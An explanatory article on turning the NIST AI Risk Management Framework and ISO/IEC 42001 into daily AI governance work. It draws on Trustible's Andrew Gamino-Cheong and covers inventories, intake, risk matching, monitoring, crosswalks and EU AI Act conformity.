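# Andrew Gamino-Cheong on putting the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 into practice

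## Who Gamino-Cheong is and what the two frameworks ask for

Andrew Gamino-Cheong is a machine learning engineer and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Trustible, a company in Washington, DC, that sells software for AI governance. AI governance here means the work an organisation does to know which AI systems it uses, decide which uses to allow and catch the ones that go wrong. Many organisations base that work on two voluntary texts. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) is guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard published in December 2023, and an outside auditor can certify an organisation against it. Both are written in general terms because they apply to organisations of any size in any sector. Gamino-Cheong and Trustible work on the next step, which is turning those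 general terms into specific tasks for particular teams.

Gamino-Cheong came to governance from engineering. According to a biography on the events site of BBB National Programs, an American non-profit that runs industry self-regulation schemes, Gamino-Cheong spent seven and a half years at FiscalNote, a publicly traded company that sells legislative and regulatory data. Gamino-Cheong worked there as a software engineer, tech lead and engineering director, and helped build its data ingestion systems, search infrastructure and a shared machine learning platform. The biography also lists a current non-resident affiliation with the Massive Data Institute at Georgetown University.

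Trustible sells software for the work that Gamino-Cheong recommends. In *Trustible AI Governance Platform*, a listing on the software review site G2, the company says its product tracks an organisation's models, vendors and use cases in one place, and turns regulations and internal policies into assessments and approval gates. (A use case is one AI system applied to one purpose, by particular users, in a particular setting.) So when Trustible advises a company to keep an inventory, assess each entry and require sign-off, it is also describing its product. The advice may be good, but each step should come with a reason that also applies to a firm with a spreadsheet and no software budget.

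The public record of Gamino-Cheong's views is mostly spoken. *Interview with Andrew Gamino-Cheong, CTO of Trustible* (Pansing, 2023) is a typical example. In this August 2023 podcast episode, he and the host spend most of the time going through his company's white paper on the risks of generative AI.

*The Trustible AI Newsletter* is harder to attribute because Trustible signed all twelve issues it published between January and June 2025 with the company's name. None of the titles mentions the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. The closest are a May issue on a common standard for how AI agents interact, which is a different kind of standard, and a late June issue giving an overview of risk management strategies. The rest cover news topics such as DeepSeek, reasoning models, hallucinations in medicine, and Trustible's own $4.6 million seed round. Opinions in the newsletter can therefore be attributed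 to Trustible, but not to Gamino-Cheong without further evidence.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce the framework as a resource for organisations that build or use AI. NIST developed it through a request for information, several drafts for public comment and a series of workshops (NIST, 2025).

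NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as the likelihood of an event combined with the size of its consequences. The harm can fall on a person, a community, an organisation or the planet. Under the framework, a trustworthy AI system should be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed.

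The core of the document sorts the work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST divides the functions into 19 categories, and the categories into 72 subcategories. Suppose, for example, that an employer buys software that ranks job applications.

Govern (6 categories, 19 subcategories) covers the organisation as a whole rather than any single system. The organisation needs policies, clear roles, staff training and a list of the AI systems it runs. Its executives must take responsibility for risk decisions, and it needs a plan for what to do if a vendor's high-risk system fails.

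Map (5 categories, 18 subcategories) establishes context. The employer writes down what the ranking software is for, who will use it, which hiring laws apply, the limits of the software's knowledge and how a recruiter will oversee the output. It also estimates whom a bad ranking could hurt, how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. NIST expects this to be enough for a first decision on whether to go ahead.

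Measure has the most subcategories of any function, with 22 across 4 categories, and 13 of them are in the category on testing for the traits of trustworthy AI. The employer tests the software before deployment and regularly afterwards, in conditions close to real hiring. It looks at bias, privacy, security and safety, and it involves people who did not build the software. It also records any risks it cannot measure or chooses not to.

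Under Manage (4 categories, 13 subcategories), the employer acts on the results. It decides whether the software does its job and should stay in use. It ranks the risks by impact, likelihood and the resources available, and chooses whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each serious one. Somebody must have the responsibility and the means to switch the software off, and people affected by an error should hear about it.

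The framework is voluntary, so the employer may do only some of this, or none. NIST writes that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist", and organisations may select among the categories. But NIST expects most users to start with Govern, go on to Map and then to Measure or Manage, and keep returning to earlier functions as things change.

The NIST framework's wording is very general. Subcategory MAP 1.5 reads, in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its aims. NIST does not specify who should set it, in what units, or how low it should be for a system that affects people's jobs. A hospital and a games studio could each satisfy MAP 1.5 with a paragraph, even if the two paragraphs had nothing in common.

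NIST openly chose not to set a level of acceptable risk, because that level depends on the application, the sector and the law, and its document is meant for everyone. That seems right, but it leaves the hardest decision to the reader. NIST concedes that where risk tolerance remains unresolved, a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable. In 2023, it also acknowledged that there was no consensus on robust ways to measure risk and trustworthiness across different use cases.

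The Playbook and profiles, which are also voluntary, narrow the gap somewhat. The Playbook, an online companion, suggests actions an organisation might take towards the framework's outcomes. Profiles adapt the framework to a setting, such as hiring, or to a technology. A profile can also compare an organisation's current practice with its target, so that the organisation can plan the work needed to get there. NIST published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

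NIST put off the question of whether the framework makes AI systems safer. The 2023 text leaves evaluations of the framework's effectiveness to future work and encourages users to check periodically whether it has helped them. Wide use of the framework is evidence that organisations find it convenient, and perhaps that customers expect it, but it is much weaker evidence that the framework reduces harms.

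### A revision under way

Version 1.0 is still the current text, but NIST will probably replace it soon. The project's home page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, has a notice that a revision is under way. A fuller notice on the online copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) cites the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026 NIST still described the new version as in progress.

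The instruction affects a fairly small part of the 2023 text. The parts that look most exposed are GOVERN 3, a whole category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and MAP 1.2, which calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. MEASURE 2.12, on the environmental impact of training and running models, might go as well. Most of the 72 subcategories have nothing to do with the listed subjects, so an organisation that has built an inventory and a testing routine around version 1.0 should lose little if NIST does only what the plan required. But NIST may well go further, and it had already promised a formal review by 2028, so an organisation would be wise to note in its own policies which version it follows.

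An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey pointed out the next day, in *AI by any other name?*, that the existing legal definitions still apply for now. The effect on the framework has so far been cosmetic. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified the day after the order, uses the new term as its title but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that some other agencies also still use "AI".

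### ISO/IEC 42001

The ISO standard covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and reviews by which it directs its development or use of AI. The AI Journal's *Global AI Governance*, an August 2025 comparison of five frameworks, explains that the standard concerns this management structure and not the AI systems themselves. The employer's ranking software, for example, is an AI system, while its AI management system consists of people, documents and meetings.

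The last seven of ISO/IEC 42001's ten clauses contain the mandatory requirements. The table follows the outline in the *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Primer* from the Global Skill Development Council (GSDC), a training body.

| Clause | Subject | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context of the organisation | Internal and external issues, interested parties, the scope of the management system |
| 5 | Leadership | Commitment from top management, an AI policy, roles and responsibilities |
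| 6 | Planning | Assessment of risks and opportunities, assessment of the AI's impacts, objectives |
| 7 | Support | Resources, competence, awareness, communication, documents |
| 8 | Operation | Operational planning, the life cycle of AI systems, dealings with third parties |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | Monitoring, measurement, internal audit, review by management |
| 10 | Improvement | Response to failures to meet requirements, corrective action, continual improvement |

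The clauses follow Plan-Do-Check-Act, a cycle that ISO uses widely. The organisation decides what the management system covers, identifies risks and sets objectives. It puts policies and controls into operation, measures how they perform, corrects what failed and starts again with a better plan. ISO/IEC 42001 borrows its structure from ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, so companies already certified under that standard will recognise it.

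Annex A follows the clauses and lists reference controls. A control is a specific measure that prevents, reduces or detects a risk, and somebody can check whether it is operating. Mohandas, writing for the professional group Women in CyberSecurity, and other guides to the standard count 38 controls under nine objectives. GSDC gives 37, which looks like a mistake. RiskProfs, a risk management site, summarizes the subjects of the nine objectives as AI policies, responsibilities, resources, impact assessments, system development, data governance, transparency, responsible use and relationships with third parties.

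According to Splunk's *What Is ISO 42001 for AI?*, Annex B gives guidance on implementing the controls, and an organisation may adopt, modify or ignore that guidance. Annex C suggests objectives and sources of risk to consider, and Annex D covers integrating the AI management system with those for quality or information security.

An organisation has to account for all 38 controls in a document called the statement of applicability, but it does not have to implement every one. SureCloud, a vendor of compliance software, says that under clause 6.1.3 the statement lists every control in Annex A, records whether it applies and gives a reason for each inclusion or exclusion. SureCloud gives the example of a control that is critical for a lender whose models decide on credit but may be out of scope for a team that uses AI only to search internal documents.

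An organisation can leave a control out, but it cannot forget about it, because the statement lists every control and each line needs a reason. The employer with the ranking software would presumably include the controls on third parties and on impact assessment. It might exclude some of those on system development because it buys the software and does not build it. If the personnel department later starts to retrain the model on the company's own hiring records, that reason no longer holds, and anyone who reads the statement can see which line has to change.

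### Outcomes and requirements

The two texts overlap enough in subject matter that NIST has published a crosswalk, a table that matches the provisions of one to those of the other. Wolters Kluwer's *Key differences between ISO 42001 and NIST AI RMF* (2026) lists differences in scope, objectives and implementation. Implementation matters most to the people who have to do the work. NIST describes outcomes and lets each organisation choose which to pursue, how far and in what order. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's processes, and an organisation that wants the certificate has to meet them and be able to show an outsider that it has.

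The AI Journal therefore recommends the NIST AI RMF to organisations that want to develop AI responsibly but are not ready for formal certification. They can start with any part of the framework and don't have to justify their choices to anyone, but no one else checks their work. If the employer never sets a risk tolerance for its ranking software, it falls short of MAP 1.5, possibly without anyone noticing. But if it seeks certification and removes a control from its statement of applicability without a credible reason, the auditor will record a finding against it.

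## Turning the frameworks into daily work

An organisation can use six steps to turn either framework into a routine that its staff can follow. It lists its AI systems, takes in each proposal for a new use and identifies the risks of that use. It then matches its existing protections to those risks, treats any remaining risks, and keeps checking the system after it goes live.

Gamino-Cheong and Gerald Kierce, Trustible's chief executive and a fellow co-founder, discussed much of this in *Member Spotlight*, a March 2026 interview with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American group whose members include large hospital systems and Trustible itself. Gamino-Cheong spoke mostly about matching and reassessment. The frameworks and related guidance are more useful for the other steps.

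The table pairs each step with the NIST subcategories it serves and the closest provisions of ISO/IEC 42001, based on NIST's crosswalk.

| Step | NIST AI RMF | Closest part of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| List the AI systems | Govern 1.6 | Annex B guidance on documenting resources (B.4.2 to B.4.6) |
| Take in a proposed use case | Map 1.1 | Clause 6.1.4, AI system impact assessment |
| Identify its risks | Map 5.1 | Clause 6.1.2, AI risk assessment |
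| Match existing protections to them | Map 4.2, Measure 1.2 | Annex B guidance on suppliers (B.10.3) and on verification and validation (B.6.2.4) |
| Treat what remains | Manage 1.2 to 1.4 | Clause 6.1.3, AI risk treatment |
| Monitor and reassess | Measure 2.4 and 3.1 | Clause 9.1, monitoring; clauses 8.2 and 8.4, risk and impact assessment in operation |

The sequence is a matter of convenience, because ISO/IEC (2023) state in the final draft of the standard that the order of the requirements does not imply an order of implementation. The crosswalk lists only Annex B guidance for the inventory, so a team that works through the numbered main clauses alone could overlook the inventory.

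### Inventory and intake

*Govern*, a chapter of NIST's Playbook, describes an AI inventory as an organised database that may hold documentation, incident response plans and the names of people to contact about each system. Organisations can build and maintain one without special software. A useful inventory lets people quickly find simple facts, such as when a model was last refreshed or how many users a system affects. NIST suggests making one person or team responsible for maintaining it. It prefers an inventory that covers every AI system, but accepts one that covers at least the high-risk systems.

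Deciding what counts as one entry is harder. Kierce told CHAI that risk often depends more on the use case than on the model. NIST largely agrees, writing that risks can emerge from how people use a system, who operates it and the social context around it. If so, an inventory with one line per product will hide important differences in risk. One line per use case works better, with the model and its version in a separate column so that somebody can find every affected use when the model changes. The model still matters because, according to *SAFE-AI*, a report from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, third-party models may contain hidden vulnerabilities or malicious code. A flaw of that kind is present wherever the model is used.

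New entries reach the inventory through intake, in which a team proposes a use and answers questions about it. Gamino-Cheong discussed intake design on a conference panel that Trustible sponsored. According to the programme entry, IAPP's *What is the “Perfect” AI Use Case Intake Process?* (2025), business teams give confused answers or avoid the process altogether if the form requires too much at the start, but reviewers miss context they need if it requires too little. The session offered a tiered process as a solution, with a quick first stage that picks out high-risk uses for closer attention.

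Kierce describes a hospital system that may have hundreds or thousands of use cases and only a handful of reviewers, so tiers make sense. The weak point is the first stage, because a team that misjudges its own proposal there may never hear from a reviewer. The first questions should therefore be factual: who will use the tool, whose data goes in, who sees the output, and what happens when it is wrong. A reviewer should also check a sample of the proposals that passed as low risk.

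### Illustration: one recording tool, two uses

Kierce uses recording as an example of how a small difference can change the risk. Recording a conversation between a patient and a doctor carries a very different risk from recording an internal call. The following made-up case builds on that example.

A hospital buys a tool that records and summarizes conversations. Office staff use it on internal calls, and a year later the doctors ask to use it in consultations. The hospital already has single sign-on and encryption, a contract that bars the supplier from reusing its data, a schedule for deleting old files and a staff policy on recording.

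The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) has a simple way to compare the two uses, which is to score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them. Suppose the risk is that a wrong statement stays in a summary. The tool and its error rate are the same in both uses, and the hospital puts the chance at between 50% and 80%, which is a 4 on the toolkit's scale. On an internal call the impact might be a 2, for a score of 8. In a consultation the wrong statement could be a drug dose. If the hospital scores the worst outcome, as the toolkit permits, the impact is a 5 and the score is 20. Pairing the chance of any error with the worst possible error overstates the danger, but the gap between the scores is wide enough that correcting for this would not close it.

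| Risk | Existing protection | What remains on internal calls | What remains in consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider gets at the recordings | Single sign-on, encryption | Nothing, once IT confirms that the tool uses both | Limiting access to the patient's care team |
| The supplier trains models on the recordings | Contract bars reuse of hospital data | Nothing, if the contract covers audio | Contract terms for health records |
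| Recordings stay on file too long | Deletion schedule | A check that deletion reaches the supplier's copy | The same check, and a rule on what joins the medical record |
| Somebody on the recording did not agree to it | Staff policy on recording | Notice to outside callers | Patients' consent, and a way to refuse |
| The summary contains a false statement | None | Little: participants correct it | Accuracy tests and a doctor's review |
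| The summary is worse for some accents | None | Little: participants correct it | Tests with the hospital's own mix of patients |
| A doctor signs a summary without reading it | Rule that doctors sign their notes | Does not arise | Training, and spot checks on signed notes |

For internal calls, the existing protections and two or three quick checks cover nearly everything, and the only new task is telling outside callers about the recording. For consultations, every line requires some further work. The last three lines require the most, and they concern accuracy and human attention, which privacy and security teams do not normally handle.

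A list like this depends on who writes it. The UK toolkit recommends that a team of end users and people with legal, security, technical and subject expertise collect as many scenarios as possible, however unlikely. Carnegie Mellon University's *Operationalizing the NIST AI RMF Framework*, a white paper from a July 2023 workshop that the university held with NIST, also recommends involving the people a system affects. One of its cases is hotel software that assigns rooms to housekeepers without always considering their safety or seniority. A housekeeper would notice this problem, which lawyers and security staff could easily miss. The hospital should likewise ask some patients and nurses about the recording tool.

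### Matching existing protections to risks

Gamino-Cheong told CHAI that most governance teams already have protections for a range of risks, particularly in privacy and security, but do not always recognise them as formal mitigations. As a result, intake takes longer, which slows adoption. When Trustible helps customers match those protections to risks, the customers often find they have already addressed most of the risks that worried them. By his account, a team that perceives twenty risks might need to focus on only two or three, and it can repeat the pattern across other use cases.

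The idea of building AI governance on existing practices has independent support. NIST suggests in *Govern* that organisations connect AI governance to their existing risk controls. The UK toolkit lets a team use its existing risk register if the register tracks risks, mitigations and owners. ISO/IEC present the AI management system as an extension of existing management structures and expect organisations to focus on what is unique to AI. MITRE takes its recommended controls for AI threats from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls, and discusses the risk that remains once those controls are in place.

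The figures are much weaker. Gamino-Cheong is a supplier describing his customers in an interview that CHAI ran to profile a member. He gave no data on how many customers saw such a drop or whether the risks they closed later caused trouble. His use of "might" suggests that he was giving an illustration more than a measurement. The starting number also depends on who lists the risks, and Trustible's own platform recommends potential risks for each use case.

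Even if the figures are typical, they measure work, not safety. The hospital's sign-on already protected the recordings before anybody matched it to a risk, so the matching alone makes no patient safer. It does free reviewers to spend their time on the two or three risks that remain, which helps a lot if those are the right ones. A count of risks also doesn't show how serious each one is. In the consultations, false statements alone could do more harm than all the risks the hospital crosses off.

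Stanford's ChatEHR, a chatbot that answers doctors' questions about patient records, shows that protecting against one risk may do little to reduce another. Stanford doctors say it keeps the data secure and private, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Digital Health Frontier Column*. Stanford's team followed 1,075 users through 23,000 sessions and found an average of 0.73 hallucinations (statements that the model made up) and 1.6 inaccuracies per summary. The column treats these numbers as low, and they may be, compared with the errors in a tired doctor's notes. But encryption and access limits could work perfectly without preventing any of these errors.

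Gamino-Cheong's advice to repeat a match across use cases also conflicts somewhat with Kierce's warning that small differences between use cases can change the risk dramatically. A hospital can follow both by reusing the facts about a protection, such as the result of IT's last test of the sign-on, and deciding for each new use whether the protection covers it.

### When a risk counts as treated

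No reference table can yet settle these matches. In an evidence scan published by MIT, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, drew 831 proposed mitigations from 13 documents and sorted them into four categories. They left the task of matching mitigations to the risks they address for future research. An organisation therefore has to argue for its own matches, and before it marks a risk as treated it should be able to show that:

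- The protection covers this system and this data. A deletion schedule for the hospital's own servers does not reach a copy on the supplier's.
- The protection acts on the cause of the harm. Encryption keeps strangers away from a summary but cannot correct it.
- Somebody has tested it in this setting and kept the result. For deletion, a log could show a test recording disappearing on the due date.
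- A named person has looked at the remaining risk and accepted it.

Measure 1.2 also calls for regular assessment of how effective existing controls are. In *Inside the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, an article that draws on an interview with NIST's Martin Stanley, Gordon writes that the strongest risk profiles pair each control with evidence such as screenshots, logs and numbers.

An Australian government assessment tool has a good format for the written record. Under *Use case review and next steps*, a team lists each risk it first rated medium or high, summarises the mitigations and explains how they changed the rating. The explanation is the useful part because it reveals weak justifications, such as citing encryption to lower the risk of a false diagnosis. The tool lets teams count mitigations they haven't yet applied, but it would be safer to leave a risk open until the control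 is running.

### Treating what remains

For each risk that remains after matching, the organisation picks one of the NIST framework's four responses. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook chapter on that function, suggests recording which risks the organisation has accepted, transferred or only slightly reduced, and telling the people downstream about them. The UK toolkit adds an option it describes as often overlooked, which is to prepare a response plan for when the risk occurs.

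In the hospital's case, the main remaining risk is a false statement in a patient's record. The hospital could compare a sample of summaries with the recordings before launch. It could also require the tool to link each statement to the part of the conversation that supports it. Trustible's March 2025 newsletter issue *Understanding the Risks of AI Hallucinations in Medicine* similarly says that doctors can check an answer faster when a system cites its sources.

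Kierce gives a reason not to rely too heavily on a doctor's review as a safeguard. Early adopters tend to understand AI and know how to supervise it, but the wider group of users who come later may not. Until those users are trained to recognise errors and to know when to override the system, requiring a doctor to review each summary provides little protection.

Kierce also wants organisations to weigh benefits, and says that AI may in some cases add less risk than the human alternative. That is a fair point, and the hospital can test it by counting errors in the notes its doctors write now. The count would not show how many errors are too many, and Kierce concedes that the science of how much hallucination is acceptable in medicine is still developing.

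### After approval

Gamino-Cheong told CHAI that many organisations have built intake processes but that governance has to cover a system's whole life. An organisation that deployed AI a year ago may now need to replace or reassess its models to support new capabilities, such as agents that carry out tasks. Suppliers often disclose little about what changed between versions, so organisations have to assess new versions themselves.

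Trustible's April 2025 newsletter issue *How Will the Next Economic Downturn Impact AI Adoption?* gave the example of GPT-4o. OpenAI added image generation to the model, which brought new copyright risks, but didn't change its name. A company that had already approved GPT-4o now had a product with capabilities that nobody there had reviewed. Trustible argued for semantic versioning, the software convention of numbering releases as major, minor and patch, in which developers raise the major number to warn users of a change that could break their systems.

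The same issue reported Trustible's transparency ratings for 39 leading language models, which ranged from 25% to 80% and fell from one model generation to the next. The decline is uncertain because Trustible designed the scale itself and Stanford's AI Index had found transparency rising between 2023 and 2024. The low level of disclosure is easier to believe, since MITRE writes that most organisations acquire large models with little or no way to determine the risks of running them.

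An organisation can learn a lot without the supplier's help. Carnegie Mellon University describes a city whose road-maintenance tool tended to favour streets in the wealthiest neighbourhoods. The developers would not share their code, but city employees noticed the pattern in its recommendations. NIST suggests testing third-party systems in ways that do not expose proprietary algorithms, and treats sparse documentation and irregular releases as warning signs.

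With patients' permission, the hospital could keep a fixed set of recorded consultations, along with summaries that doctors have corrected. When the supplier announces a new model, the hospital runs the old and new versions on the recordings and compares their errors before it switches. This only works if the supplier gives notice and lets customers stay on the old version for a while, so the hospital should include both terms in the contract.

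Organisations also need to decide in advance which events reopen an assessment. Trustible's March 2025 newsletter gives a new model version and a customer's report of an incident as examples, and the UK toolkit adds changes in data, in the context of use and in outside conditions. For the recording tool, a workable list would be:

- The supplier changes the model: rerun the comparison on the fixed set.
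- The tool gains a function, such as drafting prescriptions: treat it as a new use case and return to intake.
- A new group starts to use it, or it reaches a new group of patients: repeat the risk assessment.
- A patient or doctor reports a serious error: investigate, and check the other uses of the same model.
- An existing protection changes, for example when the supplier's contract comes up for renewal: reopen every risk that relied on it.
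- A year passes without any of these: review the assessment anyway.

The trigger for changed protections matters more for an organisation that follows Gamino-Cheong's advice. If fifteen risks across ten use cases depend on one contract clause, a lawyer who edits that clause can reopen all fifteen without knowing it. The record of matches should therefore be searchable by protection as well as by use case. According to the UK toolkit, treatments can also lose their effect over time, which is a reason to retest them even when nobody has changed anything.

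In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, built on Kurt Gödel's logic, that supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems for security. It is less settled who should do which part of the monitoring. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026), a November bulletin on a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists the division of responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as future work. Until that work is done, a buyer has to agree on responsibilities with each supplier. Gordon suggests asking each one who owns the risk, which tests it ran, how it monitors the system, what happened after a failure and whether the customer can see the logs.

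## Mapping one set of work to several frameworks and laws

The steps so far leave an organisation with an inventory, risk scores, test results and signed decisions. A customer might ask whether the employer with the ranking software follows the NIST AI RMF, an auditor might want evidence for ISO/IEC 42001, and a regulator might want proof that the employer obeyed the law. With a crosswalk between these requirements, the employer can run one bias test and use the result for all three.

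The case for this mapping gets stronger as laws multiply. According to *AI Regulation Keeps Evolving* (2026), an article by the American audit firm Schellman, 45 US states had proposed more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026 by mid-May. Schellman advises companies to start from ISO/IEC 42001 rather than build around a single law, because it says every regulation shares the same basic governance requirements. The firm sells audits against that standard, and "every" is too strong. But the advice against building around a single law is sound whichever framework a company starts with.

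In January 2024, the first issue of Trustible's newsletter included an early comparison of the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act, in the form of a cheat sheet. ISO/IEC 42001 was then a month old, and the AI Act would not enter into force until August. The EU has since amended the Act, so the comparison is now mostly of historical interest. The company signed the issue as a team, and Gamino-Cheong does not appear to have spoken publicly about matching one framework to another.

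Trustible called all three texts "compliance frameworks", although only the AI Act is law. Modulos, another vendor, writes that any serious AI operation has to satisfy all three in parallel. That is too strong, since the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary, but Modulos is right that the three are not alternatives to one another.

### One row of NIST's crosswalk

Govern 1.3 covers how an organisation decides how much risk management it needs, given its risk tolerance. In its crosswalk, NIST matches this subcategory to clauses 6.1.1 (general), 6.1.2 (AI risk assessment) and 6.1.3 (AI risk treatment) of ISO/IEC 42001. The crosswalk gives only numbers and titles, so readers have to work out how far the provisions agree.

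Suppose the employer writes one risk-assessment record for its ranking software. The employer multiplies likelihood by impact, as the hospital did, and does not allow a hiring tool to go live with a score above 8. The assessor worries that the software ranks older applicants too low, and gives this risk a 3 for likelihood and a 4 for impact. The score of 12 is over the limit, so the employer orders a bias test before launch and another every quarter, and has recruiters read a sample of low-ranked applications. If the first test goes well, the assessor lowers the likelihood to 2, which reduces the score to 8, and the head of personnel signs.

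| In the record | Evidence for Govern 1.3 | Evidence for ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| The limit of 8 | The risk tolerance behind the decision | A criterion for acceptable risk (6.1.1) |
| The score of 12, with reasons | Why this tool needs extra work | A completed risk assessment (6.1.2) |
| The tests and the sampling | The level of risk management chosen | The treatment chosen (6.1.3) |
| The signature on the remaining 8 | Proof that somebody applied the tolerance | Acceptance of the remaining risk (6.1.3) |
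| Missing from the record | The general rule on how much work each system needs | The method that all assessors follow, the statement of applicability, the impact assessment |

Govern 1.3 concerns a process, and one record shows only that the employer followed some process once. Even if the employer had assessed its other AI tools with no limit, the record for the ranking software would look the same. A record about one tool also cannot replace the statement of applicability, which covers every control in Annex A. The impact assessment has its own clause, 6.1.4. NIST lists that clause beside other subcategories, including Map 1.1 and Manage 1.2, but not beside Govern 1.3, so an employer that worked only from the Govern 1.3 row would miss it.

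The crosswalk also needs checking before anyone relies on it. Its heading reads "FDIS 42001", so NIST used the final draft of the standard, not the text published in December 2023. The two may differ very little, but an auditor will use the published one. Some guidance items have inconsistent titles. B.2.2 is "AI policy" in several rows but "Customers" in the row for Map 1.4, and B.3.2 is "AI roles and responsibilities" in two rows but "Management review inputs" in the row for Govern 3.2.

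### Why a match is not equivalence

Even a correct match may show only that two provisions deal with related subjects. Govern 1.7 calls for a safe way to retire AI systems, but the only ISO provision NIST matches to it is guidance on operation and monitoring. An organisation could monitor a system well without having any plan for retiring it. Measure 2.11 calls for an evaluation of fairness and bias, and NIST matches it to guidance on assessing impacts on individuals and society. An organisation could name bias as a risk in its impact assessment without ever testing the system for it.

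Matched provisions can also apply to different subjects and different organizations. ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organization's management system, while much of the AI Act concerns the individual AI system. Article 17 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, roughly the company that develops it or puts it on the market, to have a quality management system. The employer buys its ranking software, so this duty falls on the supplier. An ISO certificate held by the employer would give a regulator almost no evidence of whether the supplier had met that duty.

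A crosswalk that lists only titles also leaves out how binding each provision is. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that drafters of European standards use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. Many of NIST's matches are to the guidance in Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001, which an organisation may modify and which is therefore a poor substitute for a legal duty on the same subject.

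A crosswalk also doesn't show whose losses count. Schellman distinguishes a traditional risk assessment, which covers what could go wrong for the organisation, from an impact assessment, which covers harm to the people its AI affects. Both frameworks address harm to those people but give the organisation considerable freedom to decide how much is acceptable. The AI Act is binding law, and its stated aims include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

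The difference can change the result for the ranking software. Few applicants learn why they were rejected, and fewer sue, so an assessor who thinks only of the employer might rate the impact of age bias as a 2. The first score would then be 6, under the limit, and the employer would order no tests. But the harm to an older applicant is a lost job. An employer that wants one record for both purposes could score each risk twice, once for itself and once for the people affected, and apply its limit to the higher score.

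The EU recognises equivalence between some of its own laws, but the authorities decide where it exists, so a company cannot limit its duties by drawing up its own mapping table. Some high-risk AI systems are parts of products that already have their own safety rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets the Commission limit certain AI Act duties for these systems where the product rules give equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems and duties concerned.

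### The presumption of conformity

According to the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, if a high-risk AI system conforms to a harmonised standard whose reference has been published in the Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets whichever requirements of Articles 9 to 15 the standard covers. Bisconti and Galisai stress that the provider still has to comply with the law. Following the standard makes compliance easier to show, because the provider can point to a method that others have already reviewed instead of defending every part of its own approach.

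The procedure starts with a request from the Commission to a European standards body. Experts draft the standard and add an Annex Z, which maps its requirements to provisions of the law. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission examine that mapping, and national standards bodies vote on the text. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it then reviews the standard and, if satisfied, adopts a decision to publish the reference. Annex Z is in effect a crosswalk with legal consequences, and Bisconti and Galisai want it to be traceable clause by clause because a vague mapping weakens the presumption of conformity and makes litigation more likely.

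The presumption of conformity comes from a standard's citation in the Official Journal, so ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not provide it by itself, however demanding the audit.

The European standard closest to ISO/IEC 42001 is EN 18286, which covers quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already called it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act in July, but providers who followed it that summer could not yet rely on a presumption of conformity.

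The law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* explains that "quality" in the consultation draft means regulatory compliance and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, not customer satisfaction. The draft let providers build the requirements into an existing quality system, such as one for medical devices, if they updated it to include all the new controls. A provider with an ISO/IEC 42001 system could presumably reuse much of it in the same way, but would have to check it against EN 18286 line by line to find the gaps.

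EN 18286 mainly addresses Article 17, which the Commission's request does not name when it describes the presumption of conformity. The preamble to the 2026 amendments refers more broadly to a presumption of conformity with the Act's "requirements or obligations". A provider should therefore check Annex Z and the Commission's decision to see exactly what it can claim. Even a well-run quality system does not prove that a particular product is accurate or unbiased. CEN-CENELEC describe EN 18286 as one of the first in a larger set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

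That set is late. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (November 2025) reported that CEN and CENELEC had cut stages from their procedure and planned a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. Several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus. The drafts concerned trustworthiness, datasets and bias, which are hard to standardise. Bisconti and Galisai note that a model can produce different outputs from the same input, and that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. A general standard can therefore require a test, but it cannot set one pass mark for every sector.

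The EU postponed the law's high-risk obligations, citing the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities. The obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, includes employment among the listed fields, so the December 2027 date applies to the ranking software.

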